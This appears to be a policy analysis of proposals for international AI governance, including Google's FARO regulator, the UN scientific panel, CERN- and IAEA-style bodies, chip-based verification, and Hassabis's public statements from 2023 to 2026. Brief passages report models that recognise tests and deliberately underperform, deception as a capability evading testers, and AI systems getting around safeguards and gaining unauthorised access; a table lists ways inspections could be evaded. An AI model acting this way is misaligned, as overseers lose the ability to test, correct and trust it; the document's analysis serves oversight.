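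The company calls the institution a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. AI companies would pay for it, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Google's main precedents are private American bodies that regulate their own members under government supervision, such as FINRA for stockbrokers and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for the power grid.

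A company would have to join once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggests starting with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which other regulations already use. It thinks this is a poor measure of danger, however, and wants to replace it quickly with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

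Oversight would begin with developers' procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework that set out levels of risk, the protections required at each level, security for the model's weights and plans for serious incidents. Outside auditors would check each year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would confirm to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. It would also give the US government early access to models that advanced the state of the art in sensitive areas. Later, once the FARO had agreed on technical standards, auditors could check the models themselves.

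At first, therefore, a company could pass an audit by following rules it had written for itself. It could respond to the auditors' findings before they finished their report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. It is also not entirely clear how much of this would be compulsory, which Congress would have to decide. The paper says that the organisations it uses as models "write and enforce binding rules", and that developers "could be required" to undergo the later audits, but Walker's introduction describes the audits as voluntary.

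Even so, this is a real change from 2023. Google now accepts that somebody should check frontier models before release, whatever their use, and that NIST and the sector regulators cannot do it alone. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that on 14 July, less than three weeks after the white paper came out, Hassabis published his own proposal for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA.

Google chose a private body for speed. In an interview for *Scaling Laws* that July, Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed whether the FARO would be strong enough. Walker said that models advance every few months, while a law can stay fixed for years. He said a private body could revise its tests as the technology changed and pay enough to hire computer scientists. It would work alongside classified government testing rather than replace it.

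For everything below the frontier, Google still relies on existing law, which it would update for child safety, jobs, privacy and copyright. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that most laws look for a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible, while AI can do harm through many small decisions. His example is a local newspaper that loses readers because chatbots summarise its reporting. If no chatbot copies any one article, the newspaper may have no violation to complain about, even as its advertising income falls. The hub-and-spoke model doesn't obviously solve this problem, because a sector regulator can only enforce the law it has.

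### What Google asks of other countries

In 2025 Google asked the US government to promote an international norm of "home government" testing, under the slogan "test once, run everywhere". A developer whose model might have abilities that matter for national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of scientific tests. Other governments would accept the results and let the company sell the model without testing it again.

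There is a good practical case for limiting how many governments test a model before release. Testing whether a model gives real help with building a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one, and governments do not share that knowledge freely. If twenty governments each examined a model, the company would face long delays and more chances of a leak. Google also feared that some governments would use repeated tests to keep American products out.

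But this is close to the opposite of an IAEA inspection, because other states would take a government's word about its own companies. It would work only if governments resisted the temptation to be lenient with those companies, a problem Ho and colleagues had pointed out. Google also proposed to build it with "aligned countries", which would leave out China, the other country whose frontier models matter most.

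Civil aviation is a closer comparison. Countries accept one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly if the certifying country meets minimum standards agreed through the UN's civil aviation agency. The agency also checks national regulators. Google's plan includes mutual acceptance and common standards, but it doesn't provide for anyone to check the testers.

Google wanted policy to align with ISO 42001, an existing standard from the International Organization for Standardization on how organisations should manage AI systems. It asked the United States to work with other countries on further standards for frontier models, including agreed risk thresholds and security measures. It also wanted American officials to argue for international frameworks "that reflect U.S. values" at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to oppose foreign rules that hindered American companies.

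Google argues that standards keep up with technology better than definitions written into law. It compares standards with national laws, but the argument applies even more to treaties, which governments must negotiate and then usually ratify at home. Standards are easier to agree on partly because they bind nobody until a law, regulator or contract requires them. Ho and colleagues had warned that standards can be slow too.

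The 2026 white paper goes further and puts an American body at the centre. Google writes that other governments would "ideally" sign reciprocity agreements with Washington, under which any model the FARO verified would automatically count as verified in their countries too. The FARO could then set the global benchmark. Gondwe accepts that this would save money and help countries with few AI specialists, but he objects that they would have to live with a standard they had no part in writing. For example, an American body concerned with weapons and cyberattacks might pay little attention to models that work badly in African languages, or to a country's dependence on foreign cloud companies.

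Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Walker in July 2026, asked him whether other countries would trust a system so rooted in the United States, and whether it might be better to design an international one first. Walker replied that governments could pursue "parallel tracks". He welcomed planned talks between the United States and China, and said the FARO would be closely tied to international standards organisations. But he wanted the leading laboratories, most of them American, to agree first and show that the system worked. Other countries could then sign up.

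Google asks for technical standards, broadly similar national rules and mutual acceptance of tests. It does not ask for an international scientific panel, a joint research centre or an inspectorate in either its 2025 response or its 2026 white paper, and neither document names the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA. The regulatory precedents in the 2026 paper are all American, except for the power-grid body, which is North American.

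Google's May 2023 white paper came a little closer to Hassabis's ideas. In it, Google called for more funding for national and multinational research centres working on responsible AI, and for shared computing power and data for academics and small companies in allied countries. These proposals resemble a CERN for AI but are more modest. Google also proposed a Global Forum on AI, in which companies, governments and others would agree on ways to test models and label AI-generated content. It would be modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies had set up to deal with terrorist material online.

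Google may have seen less need for new international bodies because it thought governments were already cooperating well. In its report on 2023, Google saw that year's summits and agreements as the beginnings of a shared international framework. Walker told a panel that alignment on AI governance was going "surprisingly well", according to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*. If governments were already cooperating well, the remaining work was to make national rules fit together, and existing standards organisations could help with that.

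### Manyika's UN report and his essay with Hassabis

James Manyika, a senior Google executive, did help to produce a plan for new international institutions. He co-chaired an advisory body on AI that the UN Secretary-General announced in October 2023, two days after the Guardian published its interview with Hassabis. The other co-chair was Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government minister responsible for AI. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, Walker (2023) lists the new body among government efforts already under way, then says it is time to "widen the aperture" and turns to spreading AI's benefits.

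The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended an independent international scientific panel to assess AI's capabilities and risks. It also proposed a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office within the UN. The members considered an international AI agency but decided against recommending one for the time being. They thought governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and enforce, if the risks became more serious.

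This closely matches the order Hassabis had suggested, with a scientific panel now and perhaps an inspectorate later. But the report is poor evidence of Google's position. It came from an international group of about forty people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and a co-chair has to find wording that such a group can accept. Google had two good opportunities to adopt the recommendation as its own, in its papers of March 2025 and June 2026, and did not ask Washington to support a panel in either.

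Two months after the UN report, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, an essay on how AI can speed up science, with AlphaFold and flood forecasting among its examples. The author note lists both Manyika's job at Google and his role as co-chair of the UN body. The essay does not mention an international scientific panel, although both men had by then publicly backed one, Hassabis in his interview and Manyika through the report.

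The essay discusses governance in language close to that of Google's policy papers. Hassabis and his Google colleague want companies to work with governments, universities and civil society, including on "a regulatory framework that fosters innovation". They would also involve philosophers, social scientists and national scientific academies in the discussion, but they do not suggest an institution to host it. They finish by saying that "we have to be both bold and responsible", a formula that Google used in its 2023 white paper and again in 2026. The essay leaves out Hassabis's own proposal, but this is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because an essay about science in a business magazine is not an obvious place to propose a new UN panel.

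## The case that climate, physics and nuclear bodies are poor models for AI

Hassabis told the Guardian that no existing institution fitted AI directly. Critics of his three examples go further, arguing that the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA each work because of a feature of climate science, particle physics or nuclear material that AI lacks. Since 2023, governments have set up two scientific panels, built pieces of a shared research effort and called for work on an international oversight body, which is enough to settle part of this argument.

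### Scientific panels

Speed is the most obvious problem with an IPCC for AI. The IPCC's sixth assessment took eight years, but the basic physics of the greenhouse effect did not change in that time. An AI assessment that took as long would describe systems that nobody had used for years. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study that measures the software tasks leading AI systems can complete by how long they would take a person. For certain tasks, that length has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least thirteen times in eight years.

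But a panel on AI can publish more often. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. They published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and another in February 2026. About thirty countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate an advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the text, so no delegation can delay the report by disputing its wording.

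The UN General Assembly then created its own body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, through a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel must give governments one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can add briefs on particular topics. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel resulted directly from a recommendation by the UN advisory body, which James Manyika of Google had co-chaired.

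The members' terms began on 12 February 2026, and they released the preliminary report less than five months later, on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027. An annual report will still go out of date, but by months instead of years, and the briefs can cover anything urgent.

Publishing faster does not improve the evidence, however. IPCC authors can reach consensus because they review a large and mature literature, whereas studies of AI are recent and often conflict. For example, the UN panel cites American data in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

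To deal with this, the panel aims to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, and no member has to endorse every point in the report. The members also list questions they cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains across an economy, how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, and whether existing governance measures work.

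Such a list could help a minister decide what research to fund, but it would be less useful to a negotiator. Governments did not approve the UN panel's findings, so the findings are easier to dispute and lack the political legitimacy that Buck and colleagues see in the IPCC's consensus.

The UN panel also raises the objection about company secrets, which is harder to answer. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. They choose the safeguards, decide when to release a model, and largely design the safety tests. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its conclusion that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", so the two bodies face the same obstacle.

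The General Assembly asked its panel to synthesise existing research and gave it no right to demand unpublished data. Suleyman and his co-authors suggested in 2023 that a panel could get more information from companies by protecting their intellectual property. That may help, but companies could still refuse. Governments would help a panel more by passing a law that requires developers to open their models to outside evaluators than by making any change to the panel's design.

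The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act if they wait for it. The IPCC faces a version of this problem, but the delay matters more when the technology changes several times during one government's term.

Political disagreement also weakens the argument for starting with a panel because it is easy to agree on. The UN General Assembly adopted the August 2025 resolution without a vote, but by the time it appointed the members in February 2026, the United States was objecting. According to the Inquirer, an American representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also said the selection of the members, whom the UN had picked from more than 2,600 candidates, lacked transparency.

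The complaint is odd, because the panel can only publish reports and has two American and two Chinese members. But the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, objected to even the weakest of the three kinds of body Hassabis proposed. The panel is also less secure than the IPCC. It relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess some of the risks that worry governments most.

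The panel presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society that lasts up to two days. The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before it opened, one of its co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, told UN News that two countries had nearly all the frontier developers, which left other countries "with a lot of questions" (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). The Dialogue is a place to discuss such questions, and its formal product is a summary by the co-chairs. The next one will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded. The Dialogue's co-chairs will also consult governments on which areas of international AI governance should come first.

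### A shared laboratory

CERN's founders pooled their money for machines that no company wanted to own, since particle physics had few customers, and they agreed to keep the laboratory out of military work. In AI, by contrast, companies own most of the advanced chips, employ many of the leading researchers and sell access to the models, and governments want the same models for defence.

Chatham House examined what this would mean for an international centre for AI safety research. The centre would depend on companies for access to models, and it would learn of problems late. Even if a company published a safety concern it had found internally, outsiders could act on it only after a delay. Good researchers might not want to work somewhere that was always behind. The companies could also use their money and expertise to steer the centre's research towards their own interests.

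The best reply is that companies have little reason to supply some things everyone needs. Chatham House's examples are robustness benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. A neutral centre could also compare models from rival companies, which no single company can do properly. CERN's voting rules offer some protection against capture, because its many member states, each with one government and one scientific delegate, can outvote any single interest.

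A centre for AI could also grow faster than CERN did. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider over about a decade. A data centre consists of many similar machines, so its owners can start with a few and add more if they can get the chips.

The old argument for CERN, that some science costs too much for one country, also applies to AI. The UN panel thinks coalitions of countries or other large backers may have to pool the data, money, computing power, energy and talent needed to develop it. This is most relevant to countries other than the United States and China, for which a shared laboratory would be a way to have any influence over the technology, even if its models were not the best in the world.

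A laboratory like CERN might make AI more dangerous. CERN has a duty to share its results, and an AI laboratory with the same duty could spread methods for building or misusing powerful models. It could lower the risk of theft by studying older models, as Ho and colleagues suggested for some kinds of research, but it would then learn less about the systems most likely to cause harm.

A joint AGI project could also speed up the race if leading companies stayed outside it, because it would add a competitor with public money. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reject a joint project even as a way to avoid racing. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. They argue that nobody knows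 how to make such a system share human values, and that the only acceptable course is to delay it until somebody does. If they are right that nobody knows how, ending competition would give researchers more time but would not by itself make the project safe.

Chatham House concludes that a CERN for AI is a credible way to do certain kinds of safety research, though it might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. It would also cover only some of the risks, because many harms depend on how people use a system and appear only after deployment.

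Politicians have compared some European AI projects to CERN, but these projects have a different purpose. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised in July 2024 to pool European resources for AI research as CERN does for physics. This led to RAISE, a pilot scheme launched in November 2025 that pools computing power, data and funding for scientists who develop or use AI. In February 2025 the Commission also likened its planned "AI gigafactories" to a CERN for AI. These data centres, funded by public and private investors, would each have around 100,000 advanced chips and let European companies and researchers train large models.

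Both schemes aim to help Europe catch up. They are closer to the July 2023 paper's Frontier AI Collaborative, which would widen access to AI, than to a centre for checking whether the leading models are safe.

The nearest thing to Hassabis's safety centre is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada were among the first countries to set up such an institute, and their joint body is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records that nine governments and nine companies agreed on 9 November 2026 to build on such networks. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

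That would supply some of the shared goods Chatham House had in mind, but not a common laboratory, pooled computing power or guaranteed access to the companies' best models.

### What an inspector would count

The IAEA can audit plutonium because plutonium is scarce, detectable and hard to make. If somebody removes eight kilograms, a "significant quantity", from a store, a careful count should show the loss. A model's weights are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the theft. With open weights nobody needs to steal anything, and the UN panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse after release as "almost none".

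An AI inspectorate would therefore have to focus on how people make models. Scher and colleagues describe this kind of inspection in detail in their draft treaty. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, a far more drastic aim than auditing, but a milder agreement would need many of the same mechanisms.

Under the treaty, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as manufacturers produced them and check what large groups of chips were doing. They would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold for Google's proposed American body is 10^26 operations, a hundred times the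 level of the ban.

Counting chips is realistic because frontier developers need thousands of them and the supply is concentrated, as Ho and colleagues had noted. The UN panel reports that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps: ASML for the most advanced chip-making machines, TSMC for manufacturing leading-edge chips and Nvidia for designing AI chips. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters and China had 15%, so inspectors with access to just those two countries could cover 90% of it.

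Even so, each method of counting would miss something:

| What inspectors count | How they would check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Manufacturers' records, shipments, searches for existing stocks | Smuggled chips, older chips with no clear owner, groups too small to report |
| Data centres | Electricity use, intelligence, site visits | Small sites; customers abroad who rent computing power under another name |
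| Training runs | Operations used, from logs or devices on the chips | Runs split between sites; training disguised as ordinary use |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests on finished models | Hidden models, later modifications, models that do worse on purpose |

A rough calculation shows how a limit on chips and a limit on training would work together. If an H100 chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, a small hidden group of sixteen would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which a run needs approval, and nearly two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

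Ten such groups could, in principle, reach the upper limit in about ten weeks, and their chips would have cost $5 million at 2025 prices. In practice, slow connections between the sites would make the run less efficient, and somebody might notice the purchase of 160 chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find hidden chips. The system could make cheating slower and riskier, but it would not account precisely for every chip.

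Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use, which Scher and colleagues make the first step in monitoring a group of chips. This can be difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and developers train it on the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing answers, which chips also do when serving customers. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could show what the chips are doing. Until these exist, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to the chips, which is a lot to ask of a company or government with trade or military secrets to protect.

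Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. The plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over the decades, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. A model trained just under the legal limit would then be far more capable than the people who set the limit intended.

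Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms that could lead to superintelligence, drawing on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. That would intrude on science much more than anything Hassabis proposed, and inspectors would have to track ideas as well as equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in how people develop AI could make the treaty less effective.

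Testing finished models avoids using computing power as a stand-in for danger, but some models can recognise when they are being tested. The UN panel warns that such a model could deliberately do worse in a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or on its own. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem when they weigh plutonium. A practical AI inspectorate would probably count chips and large training runs to decide where to look, then test the models it found.

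Even a perfect method of counting would not persuade countries to accept inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. An AI inspectorate would instead have to focus on the leading powers, the United States and China, which could do the most to block it.

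Arms control between rivals may be a better guide than the IAEA. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites even though neither side trusted the other. Similarly, the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would at first be run by the United States and China, and each would verify the other's compliance by its own means. They accept that the political will for this does not yet exist. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which helps explain why neither country wants to stop first.

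Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that government's rules and enforcement met agreed standards. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries, as in the July 2023 paper, and would also limit exports of advanced chips to those countries.

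Such an organisation could check the "home government" testers in Google's plan. But a country could pass strict laws and enforce them leniently against its own companies. Trager's proposal also leaves out military AI, and the trade restrictions would have little force unless the United States and China, the largest markets and the main developers, took part.

### The joint statement of September 2026

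In September 2026 a group of governments called for steps towards a body with some of these functions. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text of the statement and names the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The statement was open to further signatures, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries when the Dutch government released it the following day, 22 September.

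The leaders cited recent cases where AI systems had got around testing safeguards, exploited security weaknesses and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies for safety protocols that included mandatory testing before release and gave independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region had access to scientific expertise.

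Finally, the leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". This is close to Hassabis's auditing agency, with the added power to convene governments. But the leaders asked governments only to explore an institution, so nobody promised to create or pay for one, and they did not say who would set the thresholds. According to the UN panel, developers still define their own risk thresholds, without outside verification.

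The countries that would matter most to an inspectorate did not sign. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology at the time. On the 2025 figures, the signatories together have less than a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters. They could open their own data centres to inspectors, but the inspectors would learn little about frontier models.

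Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google did not. The declaration welcomes the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation. It has the support of more of the leading AI companies than the call did, but it proposes less international oversight. National authorities would oversee safety standards, and independent third parties would carry out evaluations. The signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with incident reporting, and they did not mention a new inspectorate.

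### How far each model has got

The scientific panel is much further along than the other two proposed bodies. The UN's panel has members, a mandate and a first report, and the International AI Safety Report had already shown that experts could assess AI on a much faster schedule than the IPCC's. Both the panel and the report still depend on what companies disclose.

The joint research centre comes second. Government institutes already cooperate on testing, and the Paris signatories have promised to share methods and results. Europe is also pooling computing power, though mainly for its own researchers and companies. No group of governments has combined these efforts into an international safety laboratory, and the joint AGI project Hassabis described at Davos is still only an idea.

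The inspectorate comes last because it has no treaty, no staff and no agreed measure of what to inspect. It may now have more public support from heads of government than a joint laboratory does, so a ranking by political interest could put it second. Hassabis's original order implies finishing a CERN for AI before considering an inspectorate, but the leaders who signed the September statement did not ask for that.

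## Whether Hassabis kept making the proposal, 2023 to 2026

Hassabis proposed all three institutions in October 2023. In nine later public statements about international cooperation on AI, he never named all three together. He kept mentioning a CERN for AI, but from 2024 he used the name for a joint project to build AGI. He called for an equivalent of the IAEA once more, in February 2025. He never again mentioned the scientific panel, which he had wanted governments to set up first.

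The ten statements are only a sample, because Hassabis gives many more interviews than these. They can show that he still held an idea on a particular date, but his not mentioning an idea is much weaker evidence that he had given it up.

### How to count a mention

On each of the ten occasions, Hassabis was discussing how countries should cooperate on AI. His words come from a recording, a transcript, his own writing or a news report. A statement counts as naming a body if he mentions the institution he wants to copy or clearly describes the same thing.

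The October 2023 interview is the simplest case. In it, Hassabis proposed AI versions of the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA, though a second-hand report in IBTimes UK left out the IAEA.

Hassabis named none of the three bodies in a February 2025 interview, when he was in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. He said that any rules had to be international, because otherwise countries would compete with one another. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, though he thought governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part.

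But in the same week, Hassabis told an audience in Paris that he hoped for a "CERN for AGI" and thought the world needed an equivalent of the IAEA. The Axios interview doesn't contradict this, because the remark about a recipe is the reporter's, and Hassabis could easily have known which institutions he wanted without knowing how to get governments to agree to them. He had not dropped the whole proposal by early 2025, though someone who read only the Axios interview might think he had.

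Summaries of a conversation can also mix up the speakers. On 20 January 2026 Hassabis appeared with Dario Amodei of Anthropic at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The opening summary of Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) says both men called for restrictions on sales of advanced chips, but the longer account on the same page attributes that argument to Amodei and says Hassabis stressed international cooperation on safety standards. The difference affects who Hassabis appears to think should cooperate, since a campaign to keep chips from China would make it harder to get China to agree to common standards.

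Headlines are even less reliable. In July 2026, Hassabis published a proposal for an American standards body, which he hoped would lead to international standards later. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) ran the next month under a headline about a call for a global watchdog.

### Ten statements

| Date and occasion | Scientific panel | Joint research | Auditing agency | Who would take part | How he put it |
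|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, Guardian interview | Yes | Safety research | Yes, perhaps one day | Not specified | A plan, in order |
| August 2024, Google DeepMind's podcast | No | Building AGI | No | Not specified | The best path |
| February 2025, on stage in Paris | No | Building AGI | Yes | Ideally something like the UN | A hope for the laboratory, a need for the agency |
| February 2025, Axios interview | No | No | No | Most nations, with companies, academics and civil society | A need, with no recipe |
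| April 2025, TIME interview | No | No | No | Countries, companies and researchers | A need for international standards |
| June 2025, SXSW London festival | No | No | No | Many countries | Essential but difficult |
| January 2026, Davos, with Amodei | No | No | No | Countries, including the US and China | A need for minimum safety standards |
| January 2026, Davos, Bloomberg interview | No | Building AGI | No | The whole world | A dream |
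| July 2026, his own essay | No | No | No | The United States first, then others | A detailed plan for a different body |
| October 2026, Dublin summit | No | No | Not by name | Not specified | A call for an international standards body |

Of the ten statements, one names all three bodies, one names two, two name only one and six name none. The joint laboratory appears in four statements, the auditing agency in two and the panel in one.

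Some other evidence is too indirect to count. Nicol-Schwarz (2026) reported that Hassabis called for a US-led coalition on AI rules at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, but the account comes from two unnamed people. Hassabis's November 2024 essay with James Manyika was mainly about science. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) covered the Dublin summit, but learning from the nuclear industry's safety practices is different from creating an IAEA for AI, so the headline does not count as another mention of the proposal.

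Some of the ten statements are not independent, because two come from the same week in Paris and two from the same week in Davos. If each of those weeks counts as one occasion, Hassabis named at least one of the three bodies on four of eight occasions. The last of the four was Davos in January 2026, and he has named none on the two occasions since.

Two omissions in a row are weak evidence that Hassabis had stopped proposing one of the bodies, because even if he still mentioned it about half the time, he would leave it out twice running a quarter of the time by chance. The panel, however, is missing from all seven occasions after October 2023. The chance of that would be less than 1% if he had still been raising it half the time, and about 13% if he had been raising it a quarter of the time. He had therefore probably stopped raising the panel regularly, although he could still have supported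 it when somebody asked.

This arithmetic treats the occasions as random draws, which they are not, because interviewers choose the questions. At Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, who edits The Economist, brought up a CERN-like organisation and said it was "a million years" from the real world. But according to the transcript in Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, she put that question to Amodei. If she had asked Hassabis, he might well have defended the idea, and the count for that statement would have been one instead of none.

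### From safety research to building AGI

In October 2023, Hassabis wanted a CERN for research on AI safety. In August 2024, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he called a CERN for AI the best path for the final few years of work on AGI. He still gave safety as the reason, but the proposed laboratory would now build AGI as well as study it.

He also said that some AGI designs would be safe and others would not, so countries should cooperate until they had built a safe one. After that, he said, different people and countries could have their own. The joint project would therefore be temporary, which makes it easier to defend against the charge that a single institution would control the technology permanently. It would also give every member an interest in what the others planned to do with the design after the project ended.

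He saw less urgency in ordinary regulation. He wanted governments to update their existing rules for fields such as health and transport, and to make sure they understood and tested the most advanced models. New rules for those models could, in his view, follow in perhaps a couple of years, when the risks were clearer. He thought the field lacked good tests for dangerous capabilities, and he considered deception the most important one to test for, because a model that can deceive its testers makes every other test unreliable.

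Almost two years later, in July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body to write and run such tests. The timing fits what he had said on the podcast and suggests that the standards body grew at least partly out of his views on domestic regulation, which he had held alongside the CERN idea since 2024, and did not simply replace a failed plan for international institutions.

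Hassabis came closest to repeating the 2023 proposal in the Paris conversation of February 2025. When Minton Beddoes asked whether countries would eventually realise that they needed global norms, he said he hoped for an international collaboration on the last few steps to the first AGIs. Later she asked both guests whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Hassabis said that he worried about such scenarios all the time, and that the people leading the technology probably had too much responsibility. He said this was why he and others wanted new institutions, including an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor both the sensible projects and the riskier ones.

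In both answers, Hassabis brought up CERN and the IAEA without being asked about them. That is better evidence that he still believed in them than if he had only agreed with an interviewer who raised them.

Besides leaving out the panel, the Paris version gave the auditing agency a different place. In 2023 Hassabis had put the agency last and said it might come one day. In Paris he mentioned it alongside the laboratory, in no particular order, as something the world needed. That makes sense if the laboratory is going to build AGI, because such a project needs inspectors much sooner than a safety research centre does.

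Hassabis also told the Paris audience that governments did not yet appreciate what AGI would mean, and that there would be a better basis for cooperation once they did. This is the reasoning behind starting with a scientific panel, so part of the panel's purpose survived in his remarks. By then Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors had published their first full International AI Safety Report, and the UN set up its own panel that August. Hassabis may have stopped asking for a panel because governments were already creating them. He does not give that reason in any of the ten statements, but it would explain why the panel, the easiest of the three bodies to set up, was the first he stopped mentioning.

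### When climate became a bad example

Hassabis was already pessimistic in Paris, where he said that something like the UN would ideally govern AI, but that this did not seem very possible given the state of geopolitics. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement, and Vice President JD Vance had used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation.

In 2023 he had used climate change as a warning that the world could still heed, but in the Axios interview he used it as evidence that the world might not do better with AI. He said that cooperation on climate seemed to be declining, and that this "doesn't bode well" for AI.

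Two months later, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis to describe the best outcome from AGI. Hassabis said he did not expect collective action to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference to the climate. He thought only more technology could solve the problem, including new energy sources that AI would help develop, and he compared AI to the cavalry.

This view is in tension with the 2023 proposal. Hassabis had wanted to start with a version of the IPCC, which exists to help governments act together. By April 2025 he no longer expected governments to act together in time on climate change, the problem the IPCC was set up to study. He could still want a similar panel for AI, since a slow response is better than none. But someone who thinks technology will have to solve a problem because governments failed to cooperate has less reason to rely on governments cooperating to control that technology.

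In the same interview he nevertheless called for international standards for building AI systems, setting their goals and using them. He said that cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the final steps to AGI kept him up at night. He described work that an international institution might do, but did not name one.

AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reports that he told the SXSW London festival that June that cooperation was the most important thing, because AI crosses every border, but that it was "looking quite difficult". He asked for "smart" and "adaptable" regulation, as he had on the podcast a year before, and again named no institution.

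### The Davos answer on a pause

In the same week as Hassabis's conversation with Amodei at Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg suggested to him that a pause would let regulation and society catch up. Hassabis said he would support one if all the other big AI companies were willing, and immediately brought up the CERN idea. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from an article by the journalist Robert Wright.

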